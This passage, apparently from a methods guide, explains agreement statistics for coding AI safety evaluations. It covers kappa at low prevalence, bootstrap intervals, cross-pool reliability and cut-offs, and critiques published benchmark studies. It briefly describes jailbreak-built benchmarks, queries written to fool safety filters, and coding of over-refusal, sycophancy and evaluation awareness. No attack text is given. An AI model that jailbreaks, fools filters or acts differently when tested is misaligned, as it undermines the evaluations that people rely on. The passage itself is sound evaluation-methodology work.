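| Cohen's kappa | Each coder's own rates, shuffled | Two coders, no missing codes; ordered categories if weighted | 0.80 | 0.28 |
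| Fleiss' kappa | One pooled set of rates | Same number of coders for every item; unordered categories | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pairs drawn from the pooled codes | Any number of coders, missing codes, ordered categories | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Guessing on some items only | Two or more coders; extended versions accept missing codes and ordered categories | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| PABAK | Every category equally likely | Usually two coders, no missing codes; unordered categories | 0.80 | 0.80 |

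### Is kappa unfair to coders of rare behaviour?

Feinstein and Cicchetti complained in 1990 that coders can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa because one category is rare. Later writers called this the kappa paradox. Wong and colleagues recount that some of them proposed coefficients less sensitive to rare categories, and others suggested abandoning kappa.

Kappa can fall when prevalence changes even if the coders' accuracy stays the same, which supports its critics. If two coders each classify 92% of harmful items and 92% of harmless items correctly, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 85% of items at any prevalence. Their kappa is 0.71 when half the items are harmful, but 0.31 when 5% are. Making a model safer could therefore lower the kappa of its safety evaluation, because fewer of its outputs would be harmful.

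Defenders of kappa would say that a low kappa is a fair warning at 5% prevalence, because most of the responses a coder labels harmful are then harmless, even with the same 92% accuracy that was good enough for a balanced suite. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are harmful. Each coder finds 46 of them but also wrongly flags 76 of the 950 harmless ones, so 76 of the 122 responses that each coder flags are harmless.

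Coefficients that avoid the paradox can also give high scores to useless coding. If two people each marked 15 of the 200 items in the rare-behaviour suite as harmful at random, their selections would overlap on about one item. Their expected kappa would be about zero, but their AC1 would be about 0.84 and their PABAK about 0.72. The real coders had an AC1 of 0.88 and a PABAK of 0.80, so neither coefficient clearly distinguishes their labels from random ones.

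The defenders have the better case for most safety evaluations because the rare responses are usually the ones that evaluators want to count. Still, a low kappa alone can't show whether the coders are careless or the behaviour is scarce. Agreement per category is easier to interpret:

agreement on "harmful" = 2 × (both say harmful) / (all "harmful" codes from both coders)

In the rare-behaviour suite, agreement on "harmful" is 2 × 5 / 30 = 0.33, so if one coder calls a response harmful, there is a one-in-three chance that the other did too. Agreement on "not harmful" is 2 × 175 / 370 = 0.95. In the balanced suite, both figures are 0.90. Evaluators should report these two figures next to the coefficient, and ideally the four counts as well, since readers can use them to calculate every coefficient for two coders.

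The rarer a behaviour is, the closer kappa comes to plain agreement on that category. If both coders use "harmful" at the same rate, agreement on "harmful" equals kappa + rate × (1 − kappa). In the rare-behaviour suite, that is 0.28 + 0.075 × 0.72 = 0.33.

### The effect in two published studies

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models with harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Two experts independently coded 1,440 responses for safety, refusal and the variety of Arabic used. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

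| Code | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 85.83% | 0.714 (0.677–0.750) | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Refusal or not | 90.83% | 0.669 (0.614–0.718) | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Arabic variety | 98.12% | 0.419 (0.231–0.590) | 0.977 | 0.981 |

The experts agreed more often about refusal than about safety, yet refusal has the lower kappa. The AC1 values imply that about 17% of the codes were "refusal" and about 44% were "unsafe". Chance agreement under kappa's model is therefore about 0.72 for refusal and 0.51 for safety. The same figures give agreement per category of about 0.73 for "refusal" and 0.84 for "unsafe". The codes are therefore less dependable for identifying refusals than for identifying unsafe responses, despite the higher raw agreement on refusal.

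The codes for Arabic variety are an extreme case. Abdelnasser and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the fact that nearly all responses were in Modern Standard Arabic, which raises chance agreement. This explanation is arithmetically correct but incomplete. The experts disagreed about 27 responses, and after a third person settled the disagreements, only 22 responses in the whole set had a regional label. The experts could plainly recognise Modern Standard Arabic, but despite an AC1 of 0.981, the data give little reason to trust one expert's judgement that a response was in a regional variety.

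The safety kappa also depends on how the researchers chose the 1,440 responses. They aimed for an even split between responses that at least one automated classifier had flagged as unsafe and responses that none had flagged. This was sensible because a random sample would have contained few unsafe responses. But under its strictest reading, their best classifier flagged only 4% to 20% of responses in the full test, depending on the model, so coders with the same accuracy would probably have a lower kappa on a random sample. Kappa also depends on the number of categories. When the experts coded safety with three categories instead of two, it was 0.598, and 111 of the 315 disagreements disappeared in the two-category version.

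Similar problems arose in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), an audit of conversations in which a GPT-4o agent helped people think about their careers. The agent had instructions not to be overly agreeable and, in one version, to ask gently challenging questions. Two people coded 100 of the agent's turns for nine kinds of move. For "validation", which covers praise and reassurance, kappa and PABAK were both 0.72, which means the coders agreed on 86% of turns. For "challenge", kappa was 0.34, although PABAK was 0.86 and the coders agreed on 93% of turns. On the turns written by participants, "insight" had a kappa of 0.54 and a PABAK of 0.76.

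Nepal and colleagues attribute the low kappas to rarity, since coders get little credit for agreeing that a rare thing is absent, and they report PABAK to correct for this. But the results for "advice" suggest that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Its PABAK was 0.92 and its kappa was 0.65. Working backwards from these figures, both coders marked about 4 of the 100 turns as advice and they disagreed on 4 others. For "challenge", they both marked about 2 and disagreed on 7. Together, the two coders applied roughly 12 advice codes and 11 challenge codes, so the two moves were about equally rare in the sample. The other coder had applied the same code in about 67% of the advice cases and 36% of the challenge cases.

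A better explanation for the low kappa seems to be that challenges were hard to identify, a difficulty that PABAK concealed. Coders counted a turn as a challenge only if the agent raised a doubt that the participant hadn't already expressed, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers call this the hardest judgement in their codebook. The disagreement probably doesn't threaten their conclusion that the agent seldom challenged anyone, because even if every disputed turn was a challenge, only about 9 in 100 turns were challenges.

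### Confidence intervals and small samples

Agreement on 200 items is only an estimate of agreement on all the items the coders might have seen. The usual way to show the uncertainty is a bootstrap over items:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the 200 coded items, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all. Each item keeps the codes that both coders gave it.
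2. Calculate kappa for this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times. Abdelnasser and colleagues used 5,000 repetitions.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If a suite has several responses to the same prompt, evaluators should draw whole prompts instead of single responses, because responses to one prompt tend to be difficult in the same way. Treating them as unrelated makes the confidence interval too narrow.

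For the two invented suites, a standard large-sample approximation gives kappa intervals of about 0.72 to 0.88 for the balanced suite and 0.05 to 0.51 for the rare-behaviour suite. Both have 200 items, but the rare-behaviour suite has only 25 that any coder labelled harmful, and kappa depends heavily on those. The same thing happened in *SalamahBench*, where the kappa for Arabic variety has an interval from 0.231 to 0.590 even with 1,440 responses.

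Many evaluators double-code only 40 or 50 items. If the coders match on 45 of 50, the 95% interval for raw agreement runs from about 79% to 96%. On a balanced set with a kappa of 0.80, the interval for kappa would be roughly 0.63 to 0.97. A sample this small might be enough to reveal a very poor codebook, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

A sample of 50 items is almost useless for measuring agreement on a rare behaviour. If two coders agree on 45 items and disagree on 5, raw agreement is 90%, but kappa depends on how many items they both label "harmful". Kappa is −0.05 if there are none, 0.23 if there is one, and 0.39 if there are two. A random sample of 50, like a small pilot, may also contain no examples of the behaviour.

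Nepal and colleagues point out that precision depends on how many items people double-code, not on the share of the collection they cover. That is a fair defence of double-coding 200 of 17,930 turns, but precision for a rare code depends mainly on the number of positive items. They report no confidence intervals. With about 2 agreed challenges and 7 disputed ones, the interval around the agreement score of 0.34 would run from roughly zero to 0.7.

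It is safer to double-code extra items that are likely to show the behaviour, such as those that a keyword search or an automated judge has flagged. Agreement on this set, like agreement on a pilot of hand-picked borderline items, doesn't apply to the whole suite, so evaluators need to report agreement separately for the extra and random items, or weight the items to match their proportions in the suite.

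Resampling items also doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of coders. The bootstrap keeps the same two coders throughout, so a narrow interval indicates how closely those two would agree on more items, but not how closely two other coders would.

### Comparing two pools of coders

Evaluators sometimes have a second group recode the same items to find out, for example, whether crowd workers can replace trained staff or whether coders in another country read the rules the same way. Calculating kappa within each group doesn't answer these questions, since the members of each group could agree with one another and still disagree with the other group.

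Wong and colleagues extend Cohen's kappa to this case with a measure they call cross-replication reliability. It compares only pairs made up of one coder from each pool. If three coders in pool X give an item yes, yes and no, and two coders in pool Y give it yes and no, there are six such pairs and three of them disagree, so the item's disagreement is 0.5. Observed disagreement is the average over all items. Expected disagreement comes from pairing every code in X with every code in Y, whatever items they belong to. Then:

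cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

When each pool has one coder and the categories are unordered, this formula gives Cohen's kappa. The pools can have different numbers of coders, and a version of the formula handles missing codes.

A low cross-kappa could mean that the pools understand the task differently, or that the coders within each pool are inconsistent. The researchers therefore divide by the reliability inside the pools:

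normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If trained staff have a reliability of 0.49, crowd workers have 0.36, and the cross-kappa is 0.42, the normalised value is 1, because the square root of 0.49 × 0.36 is also 0.42. The two pools then disagree with each other no more than expected from the inconsistency within each pool. If the cross-kappa were 0.21, the normalised value would be 0.5, and the evaluators should check whether the pools read the codebook differently. The normalised value roughly estimates the correlation between the pools' average scores for each item, after allowing for noise. In the researchers' dataset of four million judgements of facial expressions by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, it correlated at 0.99 with an older statistic that estimates the same correlation.

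Two pools can reach a normalised value of 1 even when their codes are poor. They might both have reliabilities of 0.2 and be unreliable in the same way, or they might share a misreading. Piot and colleagues describe cross-replication reliability as better suited to subjective tasks than kappa, because kappa treats every disagreement as an error. But cross-kappa counts disagreements in the same way, so the benefit comes from comparing disagreement between pools with disagreement inside them.

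### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe a kappa as "substantial" or "acceptable". Most of these labels go back to a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch gave no evidence for the boundaries, which were their own opinion. Fleiss later proposed a different scale on no firmer basis, with "excellent" above 0.75 and "poor" below 0.40. Krippendorff's rule for alpha is stricter. Social scientists who follow it rely on data at 0.80 or above, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Krippendorff argues that the minimum should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, which justifies having a minimum but not those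 two numbers.

The effect of unreliable codes on correlations gives no mathematical basis for a reliability cut-off at 0.80, 0.667 or 0.60. Under the usual assumptions about random error, when codes are correlated with something measured perfectly, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. The observed correlation is therefore 11% lower than the true one at a reliability of 0.80, 18% lower at 0.667 and 23% lower at 0.60. The loss grows steadily as reliability falls, with no sharp change at any of these values.

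With a fixed cut-off, the same coders can also pass on one suite and fail on another. The coders who were right 92% of the time would pass Krippendorff's lower limit if half the items were harmful, but fall far below it if only 5% were. The number of categories matters too. Two coders who are right 85% of the time and spread their errors evenly have a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.69 with ten.

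Sampling error makes the boundaries look even less meaningful. The refusal kappa in *SalamahBench*, 0.669, is just above 0.667, but its interval runs from 0.614 to 0.718. That interval also overlaps the one for response safety, so the evidence that refusal has the lower kappa is not conclusive. Because the experts coded the same responses for both, the proper test would be a bootstrap of the difference. In the reflection-agent audit, the kappa of 0.65 for "advice" is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but low enough to be discarded under Krippendorff's rule.

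Wong and colleagues argue that universal cut-offs are too strict for modern data, which often come from varied crowd workers judging subjective matters. They cite reliabilities of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxic comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences, and propose comparing each figure with a replication on the same items. Their examples show that a cut-off of 0.6 would exclude a lot of widely used data, but they don't show that the data are good enough for their uses. For example, a reliability of 0.3 may be normal for toxicity judgements but too low to tell which of two models is more toxic.

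It is more useful to check whether the disagreements could change the decision. In the rare-behaviour suite, the harmful rate is 2.5% if none of the 20 disputed responses counts as harmful and 12.5% if they all do. If the developer has decided in advance not to release a model with a rate above 15%, the model passes either way, despite a kappa of 0.28. If the limit is 5%, the outcome depends on the disputed responses, and the evaluators need to resolve them or improve the codebook before anyone relies on the result.

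## How ambiguity differs between evaluation suites

Evaluators who expect coders to disagree a lot on a suite can plan for more coders or a longer pilot. Published agreement figures are only a rough guide, because researchers calculate them in different ways and from very different samples.

### Measuring how ambiguous a suite is

The simplest measure of ambiguity is the share of items on which the coders split, meaning they did not all choose the same code. In the stalking suite, the coders split on 20 of 200 items, or 10%. This share rises with the number of coders. Suppose each coder independently has a 20% chance of choosing the less common code on each item. Two coders will split on 32% of the items, three coders on 48%, and ten coders on 89%, although the items are the same. Evaluators should therefore compare these shares only between suites with the same number of coders per item.

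Like raw agreement, the share of split items can make a suite look clearer than it is if the behaviour is rare. In the stalking suite, the coders split on 20 of the 36 items (56%) that at least one of them called harmful.

With five or more codes per item, evaluators can also calculate entropy, which measures how evenly the codes are spread:

H = −(sum of p × log2 p over the categories)

Here p is the share of coders who chose a category. If ten coders split 8–2, the entropy H is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72. A unanimous item scores 0, a 9–1 split scores 0.47, and a 5–5 split scores 1, the maximum for two categories. The maximum for four categories is 2, so evaluators should divide H by the maximum before comparing suites with different numbers of categories. With only two coders, every item scores either 0 or 1, so entropy adds nothing beyond whether they agreed.

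These measures can make the same amount of dissent look different. For example, two hypothetical suites might each have ten items, ten coders and two categories.

| | Suite X | Suite Y |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | All ten items split 9–1 | Eight items unanimous, two split 5–5 |
| Minority codes | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Share of split items | 100% | 20% |
| Average entropy | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Pairs of coders that disagree | 20% | 11% |

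The items in suite X may be clear even though the suite looks worse on the last three measures. If the same person dissented every time, that person probably misread a rule or has a different threshold from the other coders, so the evaluators need to know who dissented as well as how often. They should read two items in suite Y closely because half the coders dissented on each.

Agreement by category shows which labels the disagreements affect. In the stalking suite, coders split on only 10% of items, but agreement is 2 × 16 / 52 = 62% on "harmful" and 2 × 164 / 348 = 94% on "not harmful". The "harmful" label is therefore much less dependable than the 10% figure might suggest.

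### Harmful requests and a narrow question

Coders can agree very closely about harmful outputs if the question is narrow enough. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built safety benchmarks from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They ran existing attacks on a few small models, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, an older suite, and selected prompts that worked against several of the models. Some attacks take several turns of conversation, so the researchers adapted an automated judge to handle these and collected human labels to test it.

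Three experts independently labelled 100 of these conversations and gave identical labels to 91 (95% interval about 84% to 95%). On each of the other nine, two experts outvoted the third, so one of the three pairs still matched. Average agreement between two experts was 0.91 + 0.09/3 = 94%, which is the figure comparable with results from studies that used two coders. If pairs of coders agreed on 91% of items, three coders would be unanimous on about 86%.

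Converting 91% unanimity to Fleiss' kappa requires knowing what share of the codes were "harmful". Kappa would be 0.88 if half the codes were "harmful", 0.81 if 80% were, and 0.67 if 90% were. The share could plausibly be high in a set of successful jailbreaks, so 91% unanimity doesn't guarantee a high kappa.

The rubric probably helped the experts agree. They judged only the model's final reply, and the rubric measures whether that reply faithfully carries out the harmful goal. They did not have to decide whether the goal was harmful, because the researchers had chosen only harmful goals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. Coders following the rubric would mark a faithful answer to a harmless request as a violation, so evaluators can't use it on sets that mix harmful and harmless requests. Coders may also underrate attacks that spread harmful content over several replies,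 since they judge only the final one.

The automated judge matched the experts on all 91 unanimous conversations and matched the majority on seven of the nine that divided them. Nine conversations are too few to estimate the judge's accuracy on difficult items, but its overall score of 98% depends on the sample containing few difficult items.

### Ten coders and a policy rule

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked coders a less familiar kind of question. Their benchmark covers 13 language settings and uses rules that a language model extracted from AI regulations and policy documents. The researchers used other prompts to generate queries and responses that either break or respect a rule. Five language models labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on whether it was safe.

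To check these labels, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants, and asked them whether each item violated a given rule. The participants needed no expertise, but their first or primary language matched the language of the items. In each language, the researchers sampled 20 items of each type and had ten people code every item, for 260 items and 2,600 codes per type.

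| Type of item | How the researchers made it | Codes that matched the dataset label |
|---|---|---|
| Seed query | A request that breaks a rule, or a slightly altered version that respects it | 88.1% |
| Refined query | A less direct request in a professional or official setting | 82.8% |
| Attack-enhanced query | A refined unsafe query with added text meant to fool a safety filter | 82.8% |
| Response | An answer close to the boundary of a rule | 72.6% |

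These percentages show how often one person's code matched the label chosen by the language models, not how often coders agreed with one another. Suppose ten coders match the dataset label 80% of the time overall. Two of them might reject the label on every item while the other eight accept it, so that 64% of the pairs of coders agree. Or all ten could reject the label on the same fifth of the items and accept it on the rest. The coders would then agree completely, and the dataset labels would be the likely problem.

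Zhao and colleagues also compared the majority vote with the dataset label for each response, counting ties as mismatches, and the two matched on 82.7% of responses. Together with the 72.6% figure for individual codes, this puts agreement between two coders somewhere between about 59% and 87%. The vote split on each response would give the exact figure.

The majority result suggests that the mismatches were concentrated on certain responses. If every coder had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, and their errors were independent, the majority of ten would match about 89% of the time, but the actual figure was lower. On 45 of the 260 responses, the coders either tied or mostly rejected the dataset label. Some of those responses may be ambiguous, and on others the language models may have been wrong.

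Responses had the lowest match in all 13 languages, so the pattern doesn't come from one badly written set. But the researchers made the responses difficult on purpose, so the result doesn't show that responses are generally harder to code than queries. The unsafe responses avoid openly malicious wording, and the safe ones begin by engaging with the request, then steer towards something harmless without refusing. Comparing seed and refined queries is fairer because both are requests, and it suggests that disguising a request lowers the match by about five percentage points.

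The way the researchers selected items probably raised all four percentages. The language models could label an item "ambiguous", and the researchers dropped any item from the benchmark that didn't get a clear verdict from at least four models. If people and models tend to find the same items difficult, the remaining items are clearer than the original pool. Agreement figures from a suite built this way are therefore not a reliable basis for predicting how coders would do on unfiltered outputs.

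### Borderline actions by phone agents

Having the same coders label both ordinary and borderline items can show whether difficult items cause more disagreement. Tang and colleagues did this with two experts who worked in product operations and were familiar with mobile apps. The experts coded phone agents' actions as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful.

| Sample | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa (95% interval) |
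|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 (0.685–0.866) |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 (0.570–0.910) |

The experts agreed slightly less often on the borderline items, disagreeing on 6 of the 40. One fewer disagreement would have raised agreement to 87.5%, higher than on the representative items. About half of the gap in kappa comes from a small difference in expected chance agreement between the samples.

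However, forty items are too few to show that borderline cases were equally easy. The 95% interval for raw agreement on these items runs from about 71% to 93%, so the published result could have occurred even if the true agreement between careful coders on borderline actions was only 75%.

The borderline items may also have been difficult for a reason that didn't affect people much. For example, an automated scorer has to decide whether a tap landed close enough to the right button, while a person looking at the screen may see at once which button the agent meant to press. Evaluators who want to test the effect of ambiguity should record who judged each item borderline and why.

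A separate experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how much the codes for agents depend on the protocol's written rule about what an agent may do without asking the user again. They relabelled stored actions from five models under a different version of the protocol. The share of safe actions fell by 12 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, and the share of unsafe actions rose by about the same amount. The share of failures to do anything useful didn't change. Because the actions were identical, two coders who assumed different protocols could disagree on a quarter of the items even if both read the screen correctly. The experts' agreement was fairly high because they coded with an explicit protocol.

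### Agreement across types of behaviour

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested the safety of ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 responses, choosing from "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" and "ambiguous". The paper reports an inter-annotator agreement of 0.67 on a subset coded by more than one annotator, and a weighted kappa of 0.67 between the annotators and an automated judge. The two figures could be equal by coincidence, but without the size of the subset or an interval, the figure for the annotators is weak evidence.

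The table below compares this result with others. Some prevalences and intervals are estimates based on the published results. "Not given" in the prevalence column means the agreement results don't include the share of items showing the behaviour.

| What the coders judged | Study | Items | Coders per item | Categories | Prevalence | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a final reply carried out a harmful goal | Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 3 | 2 | Not given | 91% unanimous (84–95%) |
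| Whether an Arabic response was unsafe | Abdelnasser and colleagues | 1,440 | 2 | 2 | About 44% | Kappa 0.71 (0.68–0.75) |
| Whether an Arabic response was a refusal | Abdelnasser and colleagues | 1,440 | 2 | 2 | About 17% | Kappa 0.67 (0.61–0.72) |
| Safety of responses in South Asian languages | Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Part of 3,000 | Not given | 4 | 19% unsafe, according to the automated judge | 0.67 (not given) |
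| Whether a response broke a policy rule | Zhao and colleagues | 260 | 10 | 2 | Not given | 72.6% match with the dataset label, which is not agreement between coders |
| A phone agent's action, representative sample | Tang and colleagues | 158 | 2 | 3 | Not given | Kappa 0.78 (0.69–0.87) |
| A phone agent's action, borderline sample | Tang and colleagues | 40 | 2 | 3 | Not given | Kappa 0.75 (0.57–0.91) |
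| Whether an agent praised or reassured the user | Nepal and colleagues | 100 | 2 | 2 | About 50% | Kappa 0.72 (0.58–0.86) |
| Whether an agent challenged the user | Nepal and colleagues | 100 | 2 | 2 | About 5% | Kappa 0.34 (about 0–0.7) |
| Quality of responses about mental health | Jafari and colleagues | 360 | 3 | 5-point scales | Does not apply | Intraclass correlation 0.27 (not given) |

The rows for plainly harmful compliance and mental-health advice, which appear the clearest and the most ambiguous in this table, differ in the kind of judgement coders made as well as in topic, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the behaviours by ambiguity. Zhang's experts answered a yes-or-no question about whether a reply did what the user asked. The psychiatrists scored qualities such as empathy, and each score depended on how they weighed several features of a response. If the psychiatrists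 had judged only whether a response described a method of suicide, they might have agreed very closely.

Differences in prevalence, number of coders and choice of statistic can also change these figures, even if the coders are equally good.

Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems, because the coders, their training and often the items stay the same. Abdelnasser's experts coded the same responses for safety and refusal, and refusal was not clearly easier to code. An evaluator who assumes that anyone can recognise a refusal may therefore use too few coders. To label over-refusal, coders must also decide whether the request deserved an answer, and their agreement on what counts as a refusal doesn't show that they agree on this.

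Nepal's coders labeled praise much more consistently than challenges to the user, and both codes are relevant to sycophancy. The rarity of challenges explains part of the gap. Praise is also explicit in the text, whereas coders can notice a missing objection only if they know what objection the model should have raised. Parikh's method gives coders that information by fixing the correct position in advance.

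None of the studies in the table had people code deception or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it), so their agreement figures would be a poor guide to either. To call a false statement deceptive, a coder needs some evidence that the model had the correct information or aimed to mislead, and the final answer may not contain any. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, some of these items would be impossible to code rather than ambiguous, and a longer codebook wouldn't help. Evaluators could show coders the model's instructions, the documents it had read, and any reasoning it produced, and measure agreement with and without that material.

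### When an automated judge chooses "ambiguous"

Some researchers measure ambiguity without having people code any outputs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 small language models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five widely used suites to find out whether suites designed for larger models give useful results for small ones. On four of the suites, each response received a score of 0 for harmful, 0.5 for ambiguous or 1 for safe, giving 715,312 scores in total. The fifth suite, BBQ, measures social bias with multiple-choice questions and has no ambiguous score.

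GPT-4o judged the responses on three of the suites. On SALAD-Bench, a classifier estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and the researchers divided the probabilities into three bands. The percentages below are averages of the rates for individual models, except in the last row, which covers 16 models.

| Suite | Prompts | Meaning of 0.5 | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
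| HarmBench | 400 | The model neither complied nor explicitly refused | 14% | 55% | 31% |
| AirBench 2024 | 5,694 | The response was ambiguous or partial | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | The classifier's probability fell in the middle band | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | The response was possibly but not decisively unsafe | Not given | 6% | Not given |

In the results of Shaik and colleagues, ambiguous is the most common score on HarmBench, where the rate for individual models ranges from 10% to 92%. Harmful responses are slightly more common than ambiguous ones on AirBench, and safe responses are much more common on SALAD-Bench. About 31% of the scores across all four suites are ambiguous. That is a lot, but the results don't support the paper's general claim that ambiguous judgements dominate across the benchmarks.

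The differences between suites partly reflect different definitions of ambiguity. If a small model answers a request for malware with a paragraph about gardening, it has neither complied nor refused, so the answer scores 0.5 under the HarmBench rules. Two people would probably agree that the answer was irrelevant, so the item isn't ambiguous by the definition used for human coders. Conversely, an automated judge might score the phone item in the stalking suite as 0 or 1 even though coders A and B disagreed about it.

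Another problem with the SALAD-Bench figures is that the researchers set the boundaries of the middle band separately for each model, using the spread of that model's scores. A response with the same estimated probability could therefore count as ambiguous for one model and safe for another. The 54% rate for Gemma 2-2B and the 16% rate for Qwen 2.5-1.5B don't show that Gemma's responses were harder to classify.

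### What predicts the ambiguous score

For each prompt, Shaik and colleagues calculated the share of models that received a 0.5. This share was higher when the responses were longer, had a higher proportion of content words, or were harder for a language model to predict. It was lower when the responses were closer in meaning to the prompt, had sentences that fitted together better, or used rarer words. One would expect this pattern if many of the ambiguous responses were rambling or irrelevant.

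The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which responses would get a 0.5, the ambiguous score. They trained them on 20 models and tested them on six others. The best classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 80% on AirBench and 83% on HarmBench, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on ambiguous responses and the accuracy on the others. Classifiers trained on either of these suites did fairly well on the other, at 71% to 75%, but poorly on SALAD-Bench, at 55% to 57%. The ambiguous score therefore follows a pattern that AirBench and HarmBench largely share.

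Models trained to follow instructions had lower ambiguity rates, with a correlation of −0.49. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early model that only continues text, had an 86% ambiguity rate on HarmBench, while the instruction-trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B had 10%. The correlation is less certain than it looks because the researchers tested 13 model features on only 26 models, and some features would probably appear related to ambiguity by chance. Parameter count had a weaker correlation of −0.27, which could easily be chance.

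A suite's ambiguity rate depends on the models as well as the prompts. On AirBench, published results for models with at least 7 billion parameters show much less ambiguity than results for small models. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found similar variation between models when GPT-4o judged responses to their prompts. It labelled 12.4% of all responses ambiguous, but only 3% of those from Grok-3 and 30% of those from Qwen 1.5. For Qwen 1.5 in Odia, the figure was 53.8%.

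Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also calculated entropy for each prompt, but they used the judge's labels on responses from different models and in different languages. Entropy was above 1.8, close to the maximum of 2, for 11.2% of prompts. The formula is the same as for human coders, but here each label belongs to a different response, so entropy rises when one model refuses a request and another complies, even if both responses are clear.

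### How the 0.5 score changes a ranking

Evaluators who average the scores treat an ambiguous response as half safe. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with ambiguous responses counted as harmful, safe, 0.25 or 0.75, and with those responses left out. This choice can matter a lot on HarmBench, where GPT-2 Small's responses were 1% harmful, 86% ambiguous and 13% safe, while Qwen 2.5-1.5B's were 13% harmful, 10% ambiguous and 77% safe.

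| Treatment of ambiguous responses | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as half safe | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Count as harmful | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Count as safe | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Leave out | 0.93 | 0.86 |

GPT-2 Small ties for the highest score of all 26 models if ambiguous responses count as safe, but is among the lowest five if they count as harmful. Neither rank is strong evidence of how it would behave if it could understand the requests. The phone agents that did nothing useful were hard to judge for the same reason.

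One model will rank above another under all these treatments if it has both a higher share of safe responses and a lower share of harmful ones. Evaluators can check this from the three percentages. If the model is better on only one of those two shares, the ranking depends on how much credit the ambiguous responses deserve, and evaluators have to read them to decide that.

Rankings on HarmBench were less stable than those on Simple Safety Tests, which has short and obviously unsafe prompts. With GPT-4o judging 16 models, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench and less than one place on Simple Safety Tests. With a Llama model as the judge, the differences were 4.5 and 1.2 places. On HarmBench, one judge labeled a response safe and the other labeled it harmful only 4% of the time. For another 21% of responses, only one judge chose ambiguous, so most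 disagreements were about where the ambiguous category begins.

Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying a model's average score by the share of its responses that are not ambiguous. The adjusted score accounts for ambiguity, but penalises it so heavily that a more harmful model can score higher. On HarmBench, 51% of danube2's responses were harmful, compared with 1% of OPT-125M's. After the adjustment, danube2 scores 0.21 and OPT-125M scores 0.11, because 82% of OPT-125M's responses were ambiguous. Publishing the percentages of safe, harmful and ambiguous responses separately would be more informative than either the original or the adjusted average.

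The researchers argue that their main conclusions don't require human labels. This is true of their finding that the rankings are unstable, which follows from the arithmetic whatever the correct labels are. But their claim that ambiguous scores reflect how hard the responses are to judge does need human evidence, because a response with an ambiguous score can still be easy for a person to classify as irrelevant. They agree that expert review of the ambiguous responses would be useful.

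Such a review could be fairly small. Without seeing the judge's scores, three people could code 200 responses scored 0.5 and 200 scored 0 or 1, choosing "irrelevant or unintelligible" when it applied. If they agreed that most of the 0.5 responses belonged in that category, evaluators could report those responses separately as failures to answer. If the coders disagreed much more often on the 0.5 responses than on the others, evaluators could use the judge's score to decide which items need extra coders.

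## How many coders each item needs

Two coders can show that an item is disputed but can't settle the dispute, and each extra coder per item leaves less money for other items. Whether the extra codes are worth buying depends on what the evaluators want: a dependable label for each item, the rate of harmful outputs from a model, a comparison of two models, or a measure of how divided opinion is. In the calculations below, N is the number of items, K is the number of coders per item, and N × K is the number of codes the evaluators pay for.

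### A label for each item

Suppose the evaluators label each item with the majority code. On one item, 90% of a large pool of trained coders would choose "harmful", so that is the pool's majority code. Three coders drawn at random will recover it if at least two of them choose it:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The table gives the same chance for other items and other numbers of coders, assuming that the coders choose independently.

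| Share of the pool that would choose the majority code | 1 coder | 3 coders | 5 coders | 11 coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Three coders are enough for a clear item. When the pool of coders splits 60–40 on an item, going from three coders to five raises the chance that their majority vote matches the pool's majority by only three percentage points, and it takes about 40 coders for that chance to reach 90%.

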